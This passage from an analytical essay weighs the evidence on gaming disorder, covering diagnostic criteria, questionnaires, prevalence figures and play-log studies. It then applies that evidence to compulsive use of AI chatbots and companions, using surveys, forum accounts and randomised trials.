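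The critics also objected that psychiatrists had borrowed the criteria from substance use and gambling. Thinking about heroin all day is alarming, but a teenager who thinks about a game all day may just have a hobby. The Delphi study later supported the critics on several DSM-5 items, which the ICD-11 leaves out. But Musetti and colleagues cite a review that found the ICD-11's definitions of gaming disorder and gambling disorder to be essentially identical, with the gambling criteria carried over whole and no clear justification.

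Griffiths and colleagues asked how gaming could be seriously problematic without being a disorder. Van Rooij and colleagues replied that stress at work is a problem but not a disorder, and that much problem behaviour is a normal reaction to difficult circumstances. Their reply is logically sound, but it gives less reason to think that people who fail at school or lose jobs over a game are reacting normally.

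The two sides disagreed most sharply about how a diagnosis would affect healthy players. Aarseth and colleagues predicted a *moral panic*, an exaggerated public alarm, in which doctors would treat healthy children and parents would restrict them needlessly. They pointed to military-style camps that already claimed to cure children of gaming, amid reports of abuse. Billieux, King and colleagues (2017), in *Functional impairment matters in the screening and diagnosis of gaming disorder*, countered that the ICD-11's explicit reference to impairment protects healthy players, and that misinformation contributes more to panics than clear diagnoses do. Van Rooij and colleagues thought this too optimistic, since newspapers and parents don't apply diagnostic criteria. They cited a South Korean law that barred children from playing online between midnight and 6 a.m. and had almost no benefit.

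Both claims can be true. An impairment requirement can keep a careful clinician from misdiagnosing a keen player, but it doesn't stop an anxious parent who has heard that gaming is an addiction from treating the player as an addict. Neither side had measured how much stigma a diagnosis would add, so both relied largely on prediction.

Defenders of the diagnosis mainly point to the people asking for help. Saunders, Hao and colleagues reported in *Gaming disorder* (2017) that clinics were opening in response to concern from patients, families and communities, and that many cases remained hidden. Rumpf, Achab and colleagues reported in *Including gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (2018) that specialised German services for internet-related disorders had increased fourfold between 2008 and 2015, and that requests for help with excessive gaming in Hong Kong had risen by more than 60% in a year. They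 argued that a diagnosis lets health systems train staff and pay for treatment. They compared opposing the diagnosis over stigma to dropping binge eating disorder because the label might embarrass people who eat a lot.

Van Rooij and colleagues answered that people can get help without a diagnosis, as they do from family therapists or bereavement services. Rumpf and colleagues thought the comparison was unrealistic, because bereavement services respond to sudden events and insurers may refuse to pay for a problem with no official name. Rising demand doesn't establish what is wrong with the people seeking help, and worried parents may have produced part of the increase.

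### Gaming as a way of coping

The critics argued that many people who play to excess are coping with something else, such as depression or social anxiety. Musetti and colleagues describe a study of 3,034 adolescents in Singapore, in which Ferguson and colleagues used a structural equation model to test statistically how well a proposed set of relationships fit the data. They concluded that the symptoms of problem gaming made more sense as a consequence of other conditions, notably mood disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, than as a disorder of their own. A good fit is some evidence for this, but a different order of causes can sometimes fit the same data equally well.

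This matters for diagnosis because the ICD-11 requires that the gaming *result in* the distress or impairment. A depressed student might stop attending lectures and play all day. If depression caused both, the student would not strictly meet the requirement, but would look just like someone who missed lectures because of gaming. Van Rooij and colleagues proposed testing for this by treating the depression first and seeing whether the gaming problem goes away.

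Rumpf and colleagues objected that one condition can begin as a response to another and then need treatment in its own right. People who drink to dull the symptoms of trauma can become dependent on alcohol, and treating only the trauma would leave the dependence in place. They also noted that the American manual classed substance-use disorders as secondary to other conditions until 1980. They cited a study in which stressed young adults who coped by gaming had more symptoms of gaming disorder than those who coped in other unhealthy ways. The alcohol example shows that a behavior can be both a way of coping and a disorder, but studies that track people over time are needed to find out how often gaming follows the same course.

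If gaming is a way of coping, a high satisfaction rating may be accurate, because the game does relieve a depressed student's mood for a few hours. Taking away the game would remove the relief and leave the depression, so excessive play doesn't show that someone would be better off without it.

Recent reviews have not ended the argument. Nagata and colleagues, who covered 51 earlier reviews, lean towards defending the diagnosis. They note that overlap with other conditions is common throughout psychiatry, and that some people's gaming problems are persistent and impairing. But they rate the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate. The University of Jyväskylä's *Five-step Guide for Media and Journalists Who Write about Gaming Disorder* says that roughly half of experts support including the diagnosis.

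### Who gains from a diagnosis

Game companies had an interest in the outcome. The Entertainment Software Association, the American industry's trade body, said that the WHO's move "recklessly trivializes real mental health issues", according to GamesIndustry.biz's *WHO makes gaming disorder diagnosis official*. Rumpf and colleagues feared that the industry would use the academic critics' arguments as tobacco companies had once used doubts about the harms of smoking. They also said that many of the critics worked in fields like media psychology and game design and had little clinical experience. But the industry's approval of a conclusion is not evidence against it, and Aarseth and colleagues declared that they took no money from any media industry.

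Defenders of the diagnosis had interests too. Van Rooij and colleagues pointed out that a formal diagnosis brings insurance payments to clinicians and funding to researchers, while players bear the stigma. Przybylski and Orben, in *Still premature to pathologise gamers*, argued that public anxiety about games rewards academics who warn of harm, since studies that find no effect rarely get published or attract grants. Two of Rumpf's co-authors worked at WHO headquarters and several others at addiction clinics. Such jobs give people a reason to favour a diagnosis, but also more contact with patients than most of the critics had.

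### What the criteria imply for the four users

Neither diagnosis covers chatbots, but we can use the criteria as a test by replacing "gaming" with "talking to the companion" and assuming each pattern has lasted a year.

User (a), whose life is intact, shows none of the ICD-11's three features but could meet five of the DSM-5 criteria. This person might look forward to the conversation all day, get irritable when the service is down, have gone from one hour a night to three, play down the habit to friends, and open the app to shake off a bad mood. The DSM-5's distress-or-impairment requirement would still rule out a diagnosis, but a questionnaire that only counted symptoms would classify user (a) as a case.

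User (b) has tried and failed to stop, and carries on while work and sleep suffer. This meets the ICD-11 criteria of impaired control and continuing despite harm. The evenings also take priority over sleep and work in practice, whatever user (b) would prefer, so an ICD-11 diagnosis is likely if the damage is serious enough. The description meets only two DSM-5 criteria, or three if the job is at risk. Although the DSM-5 is usually the looser standard, user (b) might not qualify under it without also having some of the symptoms that the Delphi panel considered uninformative.

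The two standards may disagree in the opposite direction about user (c), who has the same damage and no wish to stop. Someone who has never tried to cut down can't meet the DSM-5's criterion of failed attempts, but could still meet five others, for example by losing interest in old hobbies, risking a job, carrying on despite known problems, being preoccupied and using the companion to escape. The ICD-11 requires impaired control in every case, but it doesn't make clear whether control can be impaired if the person has never tried to limit their use. A clinician might infer impairment from the lost sleep, or might conclude that user (c) is doing what they have decided to do and record the equivalent of hazardous gaming.

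User (c)'s contentment would not rule out a diagnosis under either standard, because impairment counts even without distress. The criteria therefore depend on a view of how a person should function, which that person may not share. Clinicians need such a view because people with serious disorders often deny that anything is wrong. But a critic who cites the diagnosis against premise 2, the claim that what people enjoy is what is good for them, still has to defend that view.

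User (d), who a year later wishes the evenings had gone differently, would get no diagnosis. The evenings caused no known damage at the time, user (d) never tried to stop, and neither list includes regret. If the regret became severe, a clinician might count it as distress, but user (d) would still lack the other features. A company that screened its users with either set of criteria would find nothing wrong with user (d).

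## How harm from gaming is measured, and what critics say

Clinicians apply the diagnostic criteria to one patient at a time. This is too slow for estimating how many players come to harm, so most researchers who do that use questionnaires. Others interview players, obtain play records from game companies, or ask people how they feel about life in general and check whether the answers vary with gaming.

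### Questionnaires

According to Nagata and colleagues, the most common questionnaire is the IGDS9-SF, which has one item for each of the nine DSM-5 criteria. Players rate each item from 1 to 5, so totals run from 9 to 45, and a total at or above a cut-off marks the player as a probable case. *Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework for clinical diagnosis* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a cut-off of 32 for the Chinese version.

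The total gives every symptom the same weight, so preoccupation counts as much as losing a job. Suppose user (a) played games instead of talking to a companion, and gave the highest answer on preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, deception and escape, but the lowest on the four items about lost control and damage. The total would be 29, just short of the cut-off. Answering 2 instead of 1 on three of those four items, perhaps after one late night and a minor argument, would raise the total to 32, enough to meet the cut-off.

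Questionnaires also depart from the criteria they are supposed to measure. *Measuring Internet Gaming Disorder and Gaming Disorder* (Karhulahti, Martončik and Adamkovič, 2023) divided each criterion into its components and looked for them in 17 instruments. All but one omitted or changed at least one component. For example, the DSM-5 criterion about continuing to play despite problems requires that the person know about the problems, so an item that left out this knowledge would measure something different.

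### Four scales, different people

Karhulahti also worked on a nationally representative survey of 8,217 Finns that tested whether different questionnaires identify the same people. *Ontological diversity in gaming disorder measurement*, by Martoncik, Munukka and colleagues, reports the results. Everyone completed four scales based on four different ideas of the problem: self-assessed game addiction, pathological gambling, the DSM-5's internet gaming disorder and the ICD-11's gaming disorder. The study was a registered report, so reviewers approved the hypotheses and methods before the team collected the data.

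Depending on the scale, between 0.4% and 6.9% of Finns had a gaming problem. The probability that the groups identified by different scales overlapped ranged from 0.419, which the team considered poor, to 0.919, which it considered good. Even when the overlap is high, two scales can disagree about many people if one group is much bigger than the other. The smallest group had 31 people and the largest about 567, so even if all 31 had been in the largest group, the stricter scale would have excluded about 95% of that group.

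The team concluded that scales of addictive gaming "seem unable to identify mutual groups with shared problems". Pennington (2022), who edited the study and published its peer review as *Different ontologies, different constructs?*, asked whether it was appropriate to compare a group of 31 people with the other 8,186. This is a reasonable concern about the health comparisons, in which the problem groups had worse mental health than the general population but equal or better physical health. It matters less for the main result, because a scale that flags 31 people and one that flags hundreds clearly do not identify the same group.

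In *Commentary on Karhulahti et al. (2022)*, Billieux and Fournier (2023) reanalysed the same data using network analysis, which maps how strongly answers to each item correlate with answers to every other item. The items from all four scales were so densely connected that Billieux and Fournier, unlike Karhulahti et al., thought the scales measured much the same thing.

Both sides could be right. Suppose scores on two questionnaires follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.8, which is high for psychological tests, and each questionnaire flags the top 2% of scorers. Although the questionnaires measure nearly the same thing, only about 42% of the people flagged by one will also be flagged by the other, because small differences in score determine who falls in the top 2%. Billieux and Fournier's result, if it holds, supports the idea that problem gaming is a single phenomenon, but it doesn't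 make a positive result on any one scale more trustworthy.

### How common the disorder is

Global estimates have the same difficulty and several others. Stevens, Dorstyn and colleagues (2021) pooled 53 studies in *Global prevalence of gaming disorder* and estimated that 3.05% of people had the disorder, with an interval from 2.38% to 3.91%. When they kept only studies with stricter sampling, the estimate fell to 1.96% and the interval widened to between 0.19% and 17.12%.

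A study that recruits volunteers can end up with too many keen players, who may be easier to find and more willing than others to answer a survey about games. The psychologist Klaus Wölfling, summarising the analysis in German, adds that the choice of questionnaire and cut-off, along with samples containing many adolescents and males, probably inflated the 3.05% figure. Men and boys had about 2.5 times the rate of women and girls.

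The wide interval is symmetrical in odds, although it looks lopsided in percentages. A rate of 1.96% means odds of about 1 to 50, and the interval runs from roughly a tenth of those odds to roughly ten times them. An interval this wide usually means that few studies remain and that they disagree. The original 3.05% lies well inside it, so the stricter studies don't show that the true rate is lower. They mainly show how much of the apparent precision came from studies with weaker samples.

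A 2026 meta-analysis by Gisbert-Pérez and colleagues, summarised by Nagata and colleagues, estimated the rate among young adults at 6.1%, with an interval of 5.03% to 7.40%. It combined 96 samples totalling 149,601 people, and the rates in single studies ranged from 0% to 63%. The narrow interval describes only how precisely the researchers know the average across studies. With results so far apart, that average is probably not a good guide to any particular population.

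One would expect the 6.1% figure to be higher than the earlier estimate, because it covers only young adults and because some of the samples consisted entirely of gamers, which pushed the rate up. Only nine of the 96 samples came from studies rated high in quality. The researchers also found signs of *publication bias*, the tendency of journals to print striking results and leave out dull ones. PsyPost's *More than 6% of young adults suffer from internet gaming disorder* suggests that the true figure might be slightly lower for this reason. But correcting for publication bias can also raise an estimate, as it did in another meta-analysis that Nagata and colleagues cover, where the rate rose from 9.9% to 13.1%.

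*Global Prevalence of Internet Gaming Disorder* (Poon, Soh and colleagues, 2026) collected nine meta-analyses, with a median prevalence estimate of 6.2%. In the three that separated gamers from the general population, the median was 8.2% for gamers and 3.1% for the general population. Poon and colleagues explain that the "clinically diagnosed" cases in their included studies cover people who scored above the cut-off on a questionnaire and never saw a clinician. *Prevalence of gaming disorder* (Kim, 2021) found that larger and better studies tended to report lower rates. If that pattern holds generally, the figures nearer 2% or 3% deserve more weight than those above 6%, at least for the population as a whole.

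### What a positive result means

Interviews can catch some questionnaire errors. In Xie and colleagues' study, a psychiatrist interviewed adolescents and their families and decided whether each young person met the ICD-11 criteria. When a parent and child disagreed about hours of gaming, the researchers checked the child's phone screen-time record. The interviews also covered damage to schoolwork, friendships, family life and health. A phone record can't show whether gaming caused that damage, so the diagnosis still depends on the psychiatrist's judgement of what the family says.

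The study also provides numbers for working out how often a positive result is correct. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with a disorder who test positive, and *specificity* is the share of people without it who test negative. Xie and colleagues compared 81 patients with gaming disorder, 81 regular gamers and 81 young people who did not game regularly. The interviewers judged that gaming had impaired the lives of all 81 patients and 16 of the other 162 participants, which gives a specificity of 146/162, or 90.12%. The sensitivity was 100%, but only because the diagnosis required impairment.

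Now suppose that someone used a test with these properties on a population in which 2% of people have the disorder. Out of 1,000 people, 20 have it, and the test flags them all. It also flags 9.88% of the other 980, or about 97 people. The share of flagged people who have the disorder is therefore

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.0988 \times 0.98} \approx 0.17$$

In the general population, about five of every six people the test flagged would not have the disorder. In Xie and colleagues' sample, where a third of the participants were patients, 81 of the 97 people judged impaired (84%) had the disorder. The results differ because healthy people make up much more of the general population, and even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

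| Specificity | Flagged out of 1,000 | Share of those flagged who have the disorder |
|---|---|---|
| 90.12% | 117 | 17% |
| 95% | 69 | 29% |
| 99% | 30 | 67% |

The 17% figure is only an illustration. The specificity behind it comes from one criterion in a clinical interview. The researchers had also excluded anyone with another psychiatric disorder, such as depression, and this made the patients easier to tell apart from everyone else. A test with a specificity of 90.12% would flag nearly 10% of a population in which nobody had the disorder. Many surveys report lower rates than that, so their questionnaires must produce fewer false alarms. But even a good questionnaire can exaggerate a rare problem. If the true rate were 1.96%, wrongly flagging 1.1% of healthy people would raise the apparent rate to 3.05%.

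Some false alarms come from people who answer as a joke. The Finnish team found strong signs of such answers, which Aarseth and colleagues had complained about. In a survey of 1,000 people with 20 real cases, ten joke answers counted as cases would raise the apparent rate from 2% to 3%, so the problem is serious for rare disorders.

### Whether the diagnosis lasts

If a positive result identifies a lasting disorder, most people who test positive this year should still test positive next year. Musetti and colleagues describe a study by Hong and colleagues in which 60.4% of diagnosed participants had a different diagnosis a year later. The overall rate barely changed, so new cases must have roughly replaced the old ones. Loss of interest in other activities and loss of control were the least stable criteria, each changing in more than half of cases. The instability of loss of control is a problem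 for the ICD-11, which treats impaired control as essential to the disorder.

Hong and colleagues pointed out that many of their participants had mild cases, which may come and go more readily than severe ones. Some people may have recovered. Chance could also account for much of the change, as in the example of the two questionnaires. If scores in successive years had a correlation of 0.8, about 58% of the people in the top 2% in the first year would drop out of it in the second, even if gaming problems were just as common as before.

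Symptoms were somewhat more stable in a shorter study. *A prospective study of the motivational and health dynamics of Internet Gaming Disorder* (Weinstein, Przybylski and Murayama, 2017) followed American adults for six months and found that their symptoms were moderately stable and had no direct link to later health. Diagnoses can still be unstable when symptoms are moderately stable, because a person who goes from five symptoms to four has changed very little but no longer qualifies.

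The harm can still be serious while it lasts. A student who loses control of gaming for eight months can fail a year of university before recovering. But because diagnoses are unstable, it is risky to label someone an addict based on one questionnaire. It is also harder to show that a treatment works, since many patients would have improved without it.

### Logs of play

Players estimate their playing time poorly, so some researchers use records kept by games and consoles. *Open Play*, by Ballou, Földes and colleagues, describes the largest open collection, which covers about 2,000 adult players in the United States and Britain. Participants gave the researchers access to their Nintendo, Steam or Xbox accounts and answered surveys for up to twelve weeks. The records show when and how long people played and, for most platforms, which game or type of game they played. In two analyses of these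 data, the correlation between reported and recorded hours was only 0.28 and 0.49.

Part of that gap comes from the logs' limitations. They leave out PlayStation and, for Nintendo, games by other publishers. They also don't distinguish active play from a game left running, or the account's owner from someone who borrowed it. On Steam, about a fifth of the hourly records added up to more than 60 minutes of play because people had several games open at once.

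The team deleted sessions longer than eight hours to remove idle time. That is sensible for most players, but it could delete the sessions that matter most for a study of compulsive use and make the logs least accurate for the people with the worst problems. The DSM-5 describes people with internet gaming disorder as typically playing for eight to ten hours a day or more.

Even an accurate log couldn't tell user (a) from user (b), who both spend three hours a night.

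### Hours played and well-being

Researchers therefore combine logs with questions about well-being. Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being*, obtained Nintendo's records for 703 American adults, covering more than 140,000 hours of play. They measured well-being in four ways:

- General mental well-being: 14 statements such as "I've been feeling good about myself", which people rated for the past two weeks.
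- Depressive symptoms: eight statements about the past week.
- Life satisfaction: a ladder from the worst possible life to the best.
- Mood: how good or bad the person felt at that moment.

The researchers converted their measures of general well-being, life satisfaction, mood and depression to a scale from 1 to 5. People who had played an hour a day more than others over the previous two weeks scored 0.08 points higher on general well-being and 0.02 points lower on life satisfaction. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero, and the results for mood and depression were similar.

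An effect that can't be distinguished from zero may still not be zero, so the team also ran an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. They reasoned that people notice a change of about 0.3 points on such scales and that American adults have about five hours of leisure a day, so an hour of play would have to change well-being by at least 0.3/5 = 0.06 points to matter. The whole range of plausible effects had to lie between −0.06 and +0.06 to pass the test. For general well-being, the range was −0.02 to +0.18, so the test was inconclusive, as it was for the other three measures.

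The study also included few people like users (a) and (b). More than half of the participants had played no Nintendo-published game in the previous two weeks, and the average was 1.4 hours a week. Some may have played a lot on other devices, which the logs didn't cover.

One measure, *gaming life fit*, did correlate with well-being. It is people's average rating, on a seven-point scale, of how far gaming supported or interfered with five parts of their lives, including work, social life and daily routines. Each extra point was associated with about 0.24 points more well-being, regardless of how much the person played. User (b) would presumably score low on life fit and user (a) high, so the measure seems to capture a difference between them that a log doesn't show.

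But the direction of cause is unclear. Ballou and colleagues note that someone who is miserable may blame games without good reason, and they cite evidence that people who are more depressed overestimate their phone use. When they adjusted for how well people's psychological needs were being met in the rest of life, the association fell to about 0.11 points. The team had drafted the life-fit questions for this study, and nobody had yet checked what the questions measure. The result is a good reason to ask users how a product fits into their lives, but only weak evidence that improving the fit would make them happier.

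### What the Open Play data have shown so far

Two analyses from 2026 follow players more closely. For *All BANG, little buck* (Ballou, Földes and colleagues, 2026), 555 Americans completed daily surveys for a month while researchers logged their play. The surveys asked how well people's latest gaming session had met their psychological needs to act freely, feel competent and feel close to others. On days when games met these needs more than usual, people also felt better about the rest of the day, but they were not noticeably more likely to play in the next 24 hours.

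The team then checked about 100,000 sessions of *PowerWash Simulator*, a game about cleaning things with a pressure washer, in which players answered questions about their experience as they played. A player whose rating of need satisfaction went from the bottom of the scale to the top would be expected to play only about six minutes longer. Need satisfaction is not the same as enjoyment, but the result fits earlier evidence that how good an activity feels does not always match how strongly people are drawn to it.

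The daily surveys also asked what people would have done if they hadn't played, which a session rating doesn't capture. In 40.2% of 14,041 answers, people named something important, such as sleep, exercise, work or seeing friends. Yet on those days their needs were only 0.06 points less satisfied on a seven-point scale. People may have made up the lost work or sleep later, or the loss may take longer than a day to appear. The question is also hypothetical, and someone who says they would have gone to the gym might have watched television.

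Sleep is one of the losses that users (b) and (c) suffer. *Late-Night Gaming and Sleep in Adults* (Földes, 2026), a draft report on 1,578 Open Play participants, examined logged play between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. Each extra ten minutes of such play a day was associated with an increase of about 0.9 percentage points in the probability of reporting poor sleep. However, people who played more at night did not sleep noticeably less, feel noticeably sleepier during the day or have noticeably lower well-being. Here the equivalence tests succeeded for all three outcomes, and ruled out a difference of more than about seven minutes of sleep for a typical difference in late-night play.

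Gaming may also contribute little to the poor sleep associated with it. In the daily surveys, people who habitually played late reported worse sleep than other people, but they did not sleep clearly worse after nights when they played more than usual. People who already sleep poorly may play games to pass the time. The findings are evidence against the idea that late-night play usually makes adults lose much sleep. They don't show what happens to someone who can't stop playing at three in the morning, because a typical participant averaged under ten minutes of late-night play a day.

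### What an average can hide

Critics of these studies can reply that nobody claimed that gaming harms the average player. Suppose that gaming costs 2% of players a full standard deviation of well-being, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 16th percentile, and has no effect on the rest. The average then falls by

$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0 = 0.02$$

standard deviations. A study that compared players with otherwise similar people who don't play would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. And if each of the other 98% gained just 0.02 standard deviations from their hobby, the average wouldn't move at all.

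Equivalence tests can't show whether harm is spread evenly or concentrated in a few players. Földes treated effects smaller than 0.1 standard deviations as negligible, but an average effect of that size could mean that everyone is very slightly worse off, or that one player in ten loses a full standard deviation while the rest lose nothing. In PsyPost's *Extensive gaming shows no harm to adult psychological well-being*, Ballou limits the claim about playing time to "most people, most of the time", which is the strongest claim such averages can support.

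This reply is consistent with the null results, but it isn't evidence of harm. Any average is compatible with serious harm to a small enough minority. To show that such a minority exists, critics have to find the people in it and follow them over time. The Open Play surveys asked about symptoms of gaming disorder near the start and again at the end, so researchers could check whether players with symptoms fare differently from others who play for just as long. Clinics already see people who say that gaming has damaged their lives, and Ballou and colleagues themselves regard it as beyond dispute that games harm some players and benefit others.

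### Harm is mostly self-reported too

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the players. They fill in the questionnaires, rate their own well-being and sleep, and judge how games fit into their lives. A clinician conducting an interview can challenge an answer or ask a parent, but still relies largely on the patient's own account. Critics who distrust satisfaction ratings because memory, mood and wording affect them are therefore relying on other self-reports with the same weaknesses. If defenders of the ratings dismiss reports of harm on the grounds that people are bad judges of their own lives, they can't also rely on premise 3, the claim that users' reports track their enjoyment.

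Some self-reports are easier to check than others. If user (b) says that work has suffered, an employer may have a record of late arrivals, and a partner may know what time user (b) went to bed. Nobody else can check an enjoyment rating of 9. But the most important fact about user (b), the repeated failure to stop, may also be impossible for others to check, because people can try to give something up without telling anyone.

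For user (b), though, the critic doesn't need to trust one answer over the other, since a rating of 9 for the evening and a report of lost sleep can both be accurate. User (d) is a harder case, because more accurate measurement could show how enjoyable the evenings were and what they displaced, but not whether the user's judgment at the time or the one a year later should count for more.

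## Whether chatbots and AI companions cause compulsive use

Researchers have studied compulsive use of chatbots for only a few years, and they disagree about whether it should be called addiction. An academic writing for CNA, in *If AI is addictive, who is responsible* (2026), says that a significant amount of data links heavy use to behaviour associated with addiction. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, question the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". Some people say they can't stop using chatbots, and there is little reason to doubt them, but it is much less clear whether the chatbots caused the problem or how many people have it.

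### Swapping "game" for "chatbot"

Most of the data come from questionnaires, many of which researchers adapted from questionnaires about something else by changing the noun. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, used the item "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success", adapted from one about gaming. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found scales adapted from measures of dependence on social media, smartphones, computers and, in one case, fast food. Some scales have been adapted more than once. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) surveyed young adults using an AI Dependence Scale that began as a smartphone scale, and changed its wording only by adding "chatbot" after "AI".

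Borrowing questions from gaming scales is reasonable if compulsive chatbot use resembles compulsive gaming, because the same questions should then detect it. But those questions can't show whether the two are alike, because a questionnaire that lists nine gaming symptoms can only detect gaming symptoms. Dagnino and colleagues point out that most of these scales assume what they should test.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder*, developed their questionnaire more carefully than most. They wrote 40 items based on the DSM-5 gaming criteria, earlier AI scales, interviews and focus groups. After surveying 1,508 adults in China and the United States, they kept one item for each of the nine criteria, then tested the short version on another 1,426 people. Even so, some items changed meaning when applied to AI instead of games. The preoccupation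 item covers people who "often found it difficult not to use GenAI" while doing something else, such as school work. A student who keeps using a chatbot during homework may be using it to do the work, whereas a game would be a distraction. This item had the highest average score of the nine, and the item about serious problems at school or work had the lowest.

Critics of gaming scales would find other weaknesses in the scale that Fang and colleagues used to measure problematic chatbot use. Five of its eleven items correspond to preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, deception and escape. The expert panel on gaming disorder did not agree that any of these helps to distinguish a disorder from normal play. The tolerance item, about spending more and more time on the chatbot, also fits anyone who keeps finding new uses for it.

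Sun and colleagues estimate that 5–10% of people are at high risk of problematic use. They used *latent profile analysis*, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar answers, rather than a cut-off. It produced four groups, and people in the highest group agreed, on average, with all nine items. Some of them may be in serious trouble, but a person who carelessly clicked "agree" throughout the survey would be placed in the same group. The second sample may include such answers, because the 140 people who appear to make up its high-risk group had an average age of 38 with a standard deviation of 36 years. Adults' real ages can hardly vary that much around that average, so either some people entered absurd ages or the published table contains an error. All the participants came from online survey panels, and no clinician interviewed them.

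Other cut-offs are even less useful for estimating how common the problem is. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* defines a high score as one in the top quarter of the sample. By that definition, about a quarter of researchers would score high even if none had a problem. The scale's developers do say it is not a diagnostic tool.

### The case against the construct

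Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues mainly object that there is too little evidence that chatbot users suffer harm or functional impairment. They also warn that calling heavy use an addiction may trivialise the conditions clinicians already call addictions. Billieux, one of the three researchers, applied the same standard to games in 2017, when he defended the gaming disorder diagnosis because it requires functional impairment. His doubts about chatbots therefore don't come from a general hostility to behavioural addictions.

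The studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed could rarely have supplied that evidence. Almost all were surveys, mostly conducted at a single point in time, and more than half used college or university students. Four studies found that people with more symptoms of depression also had higher scores for compulsive or addictive AI use, but they don't establish which came first. Sun and colleagues cite a study in which mental health problems were linked to AI dependence through using AI for escape or company, but not through using it for entertainment or practical tasks. The old argument about gaming as a way of coping is at least as plausible for chatbots, since a chatbot can respond to a person's distress.

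Still, a lack of evidence of impairment means less when few researchers have looked for it. The surveys mostly reached students who use chatbots for coursework. Researchers who want to find people whose lives an AI companion has damaged have to recruit where those people are likely to be.

### People who say they can't stop

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) analyses posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums, 334 in total according to PsyPost. The posters described chatbots that dominated their thoughts, distress when they couldn't get access, and failed attempts to quit. In the most common type of addiction, which the researchers call escapist roleplay, people became absorbed in fictional worlds they created with the chatbot, and some preferred these worlds to their own lives. Karen Shen, the study's first author, told CTVNews.ca about one person who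 had felt physical chest pain when not talking to a chatbot (CP24, 2026).

These accounts are much closer to user (b) than any questionnaire score is, because people described in their own words what they had tried and how it failed. But nobody checked them, and forums where people discuss chatbot addiction attract those who think they have it. A large collection of such posts can show what the problem is like, but it gives no idea of how many users never had anything to post about. Some of the writers had also managed to cut down, according to the University of British Columbia's article *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*

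Others have looked for help from people with the same problem. Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous (ITAA), which runs free meetings based on the twelve steps of Alcoholics Anonymous, now lists AI addiction among the problems it covers. In late 2026 Wired reported an influx of chatbot users to ITAA. According to K-News' *Некоторые пользователи чат-ботов начали обращаться к программе «12 шагов»* (2026), the magazine gave no figures for the influx but said that ITAA holds about 100 online and 30 in-person meetings a week. More than 40 people joined the video meeting that Wired's reporter attended, according to Lenta.ru's *Зависимые от ИИ начали собираться на встречи анонимных нейроголиков* (2026).

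Someone who spends an evening telling strangers that they can't stop is more convincing than someone who ticks a box on a survey. But the weekly total of meetings is weak evidence about chatbots, because the fellowship also helps people with gaming, pornography, online shopping and television. Some newcomers may have had trouble with one technology after another, and for them the chatbot could be the latest outlet for a compulsion that began before chatbots existed.

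There is also a little evidence about how strongly people want to use AI. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites a study in which young adults in Bogotá, under certain conditions, found AI tools more rewarding than money. That might be a sign of craving, or a sensible preference if the tool saves a student more work than the money is worth.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

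Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The trial compared text with voice, and different types of conversation. At first, voice seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text did, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Whatever version they used, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, and they scored higher on problematic use.

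That last result is the one most often quoted as evidence that chatbots do harm, but it is the part of the trial that randomisation doesn't support. The researchers randomly assigned people to a type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how much to talk. Suppose the lonelier half talked for 20 minutes a day and the rest for five, and the chatbot affected nobody. Heavy users would still be lonelier. The same problem affects a survey of Danish high school students, cited in the article that describes the Bogotá study, in which those who talked to chatbots as friends were lonelier and felt less supported than non-users.

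OpenAI also analysed millions of ChatGPT interactions. According to Sun and colleagues' summary, that analysis and the trial together link heavier use to loneliness, emotional dependence and less offline contact. Like video game logs, usage records can't show how a person would otherwise have spent the time.

### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by taking AI away from people who already used it. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Before the trial, 84.4% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about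 3% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

The differences between the groups, in standard deviations, were:

| Outcome | Fourteen days minus one day |
|---|---|
| Loneliness, during the trial | −0.10 (*p* = 0.03) |
| Loneliness, two weeks afterwards | −0.16 (*p* = 0.02) |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 |
| Emotional state and general well-being | no clear difference |
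| Daily working time | no clear difference |
| Problematic use, two weeks afterwards | −0.12 (*p* = 0.08, no clear difference) |

A fall in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Of those who gave up AI for two weeks, 41.5% said their social lives had improved and 42.3% reported little or no change. Some had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues instead of asking a chatbot. People who gave up AI may have been less lonely because they needed others more often.

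The result is fragile. Zhao and colleagues planned the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, but the main effect was a third of that size. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel more sociable. A quarter of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Afterwards, the two-week group reported using AI much less than the others, but the ChatGPT records of the 326 people who shared them showed no clear difference.

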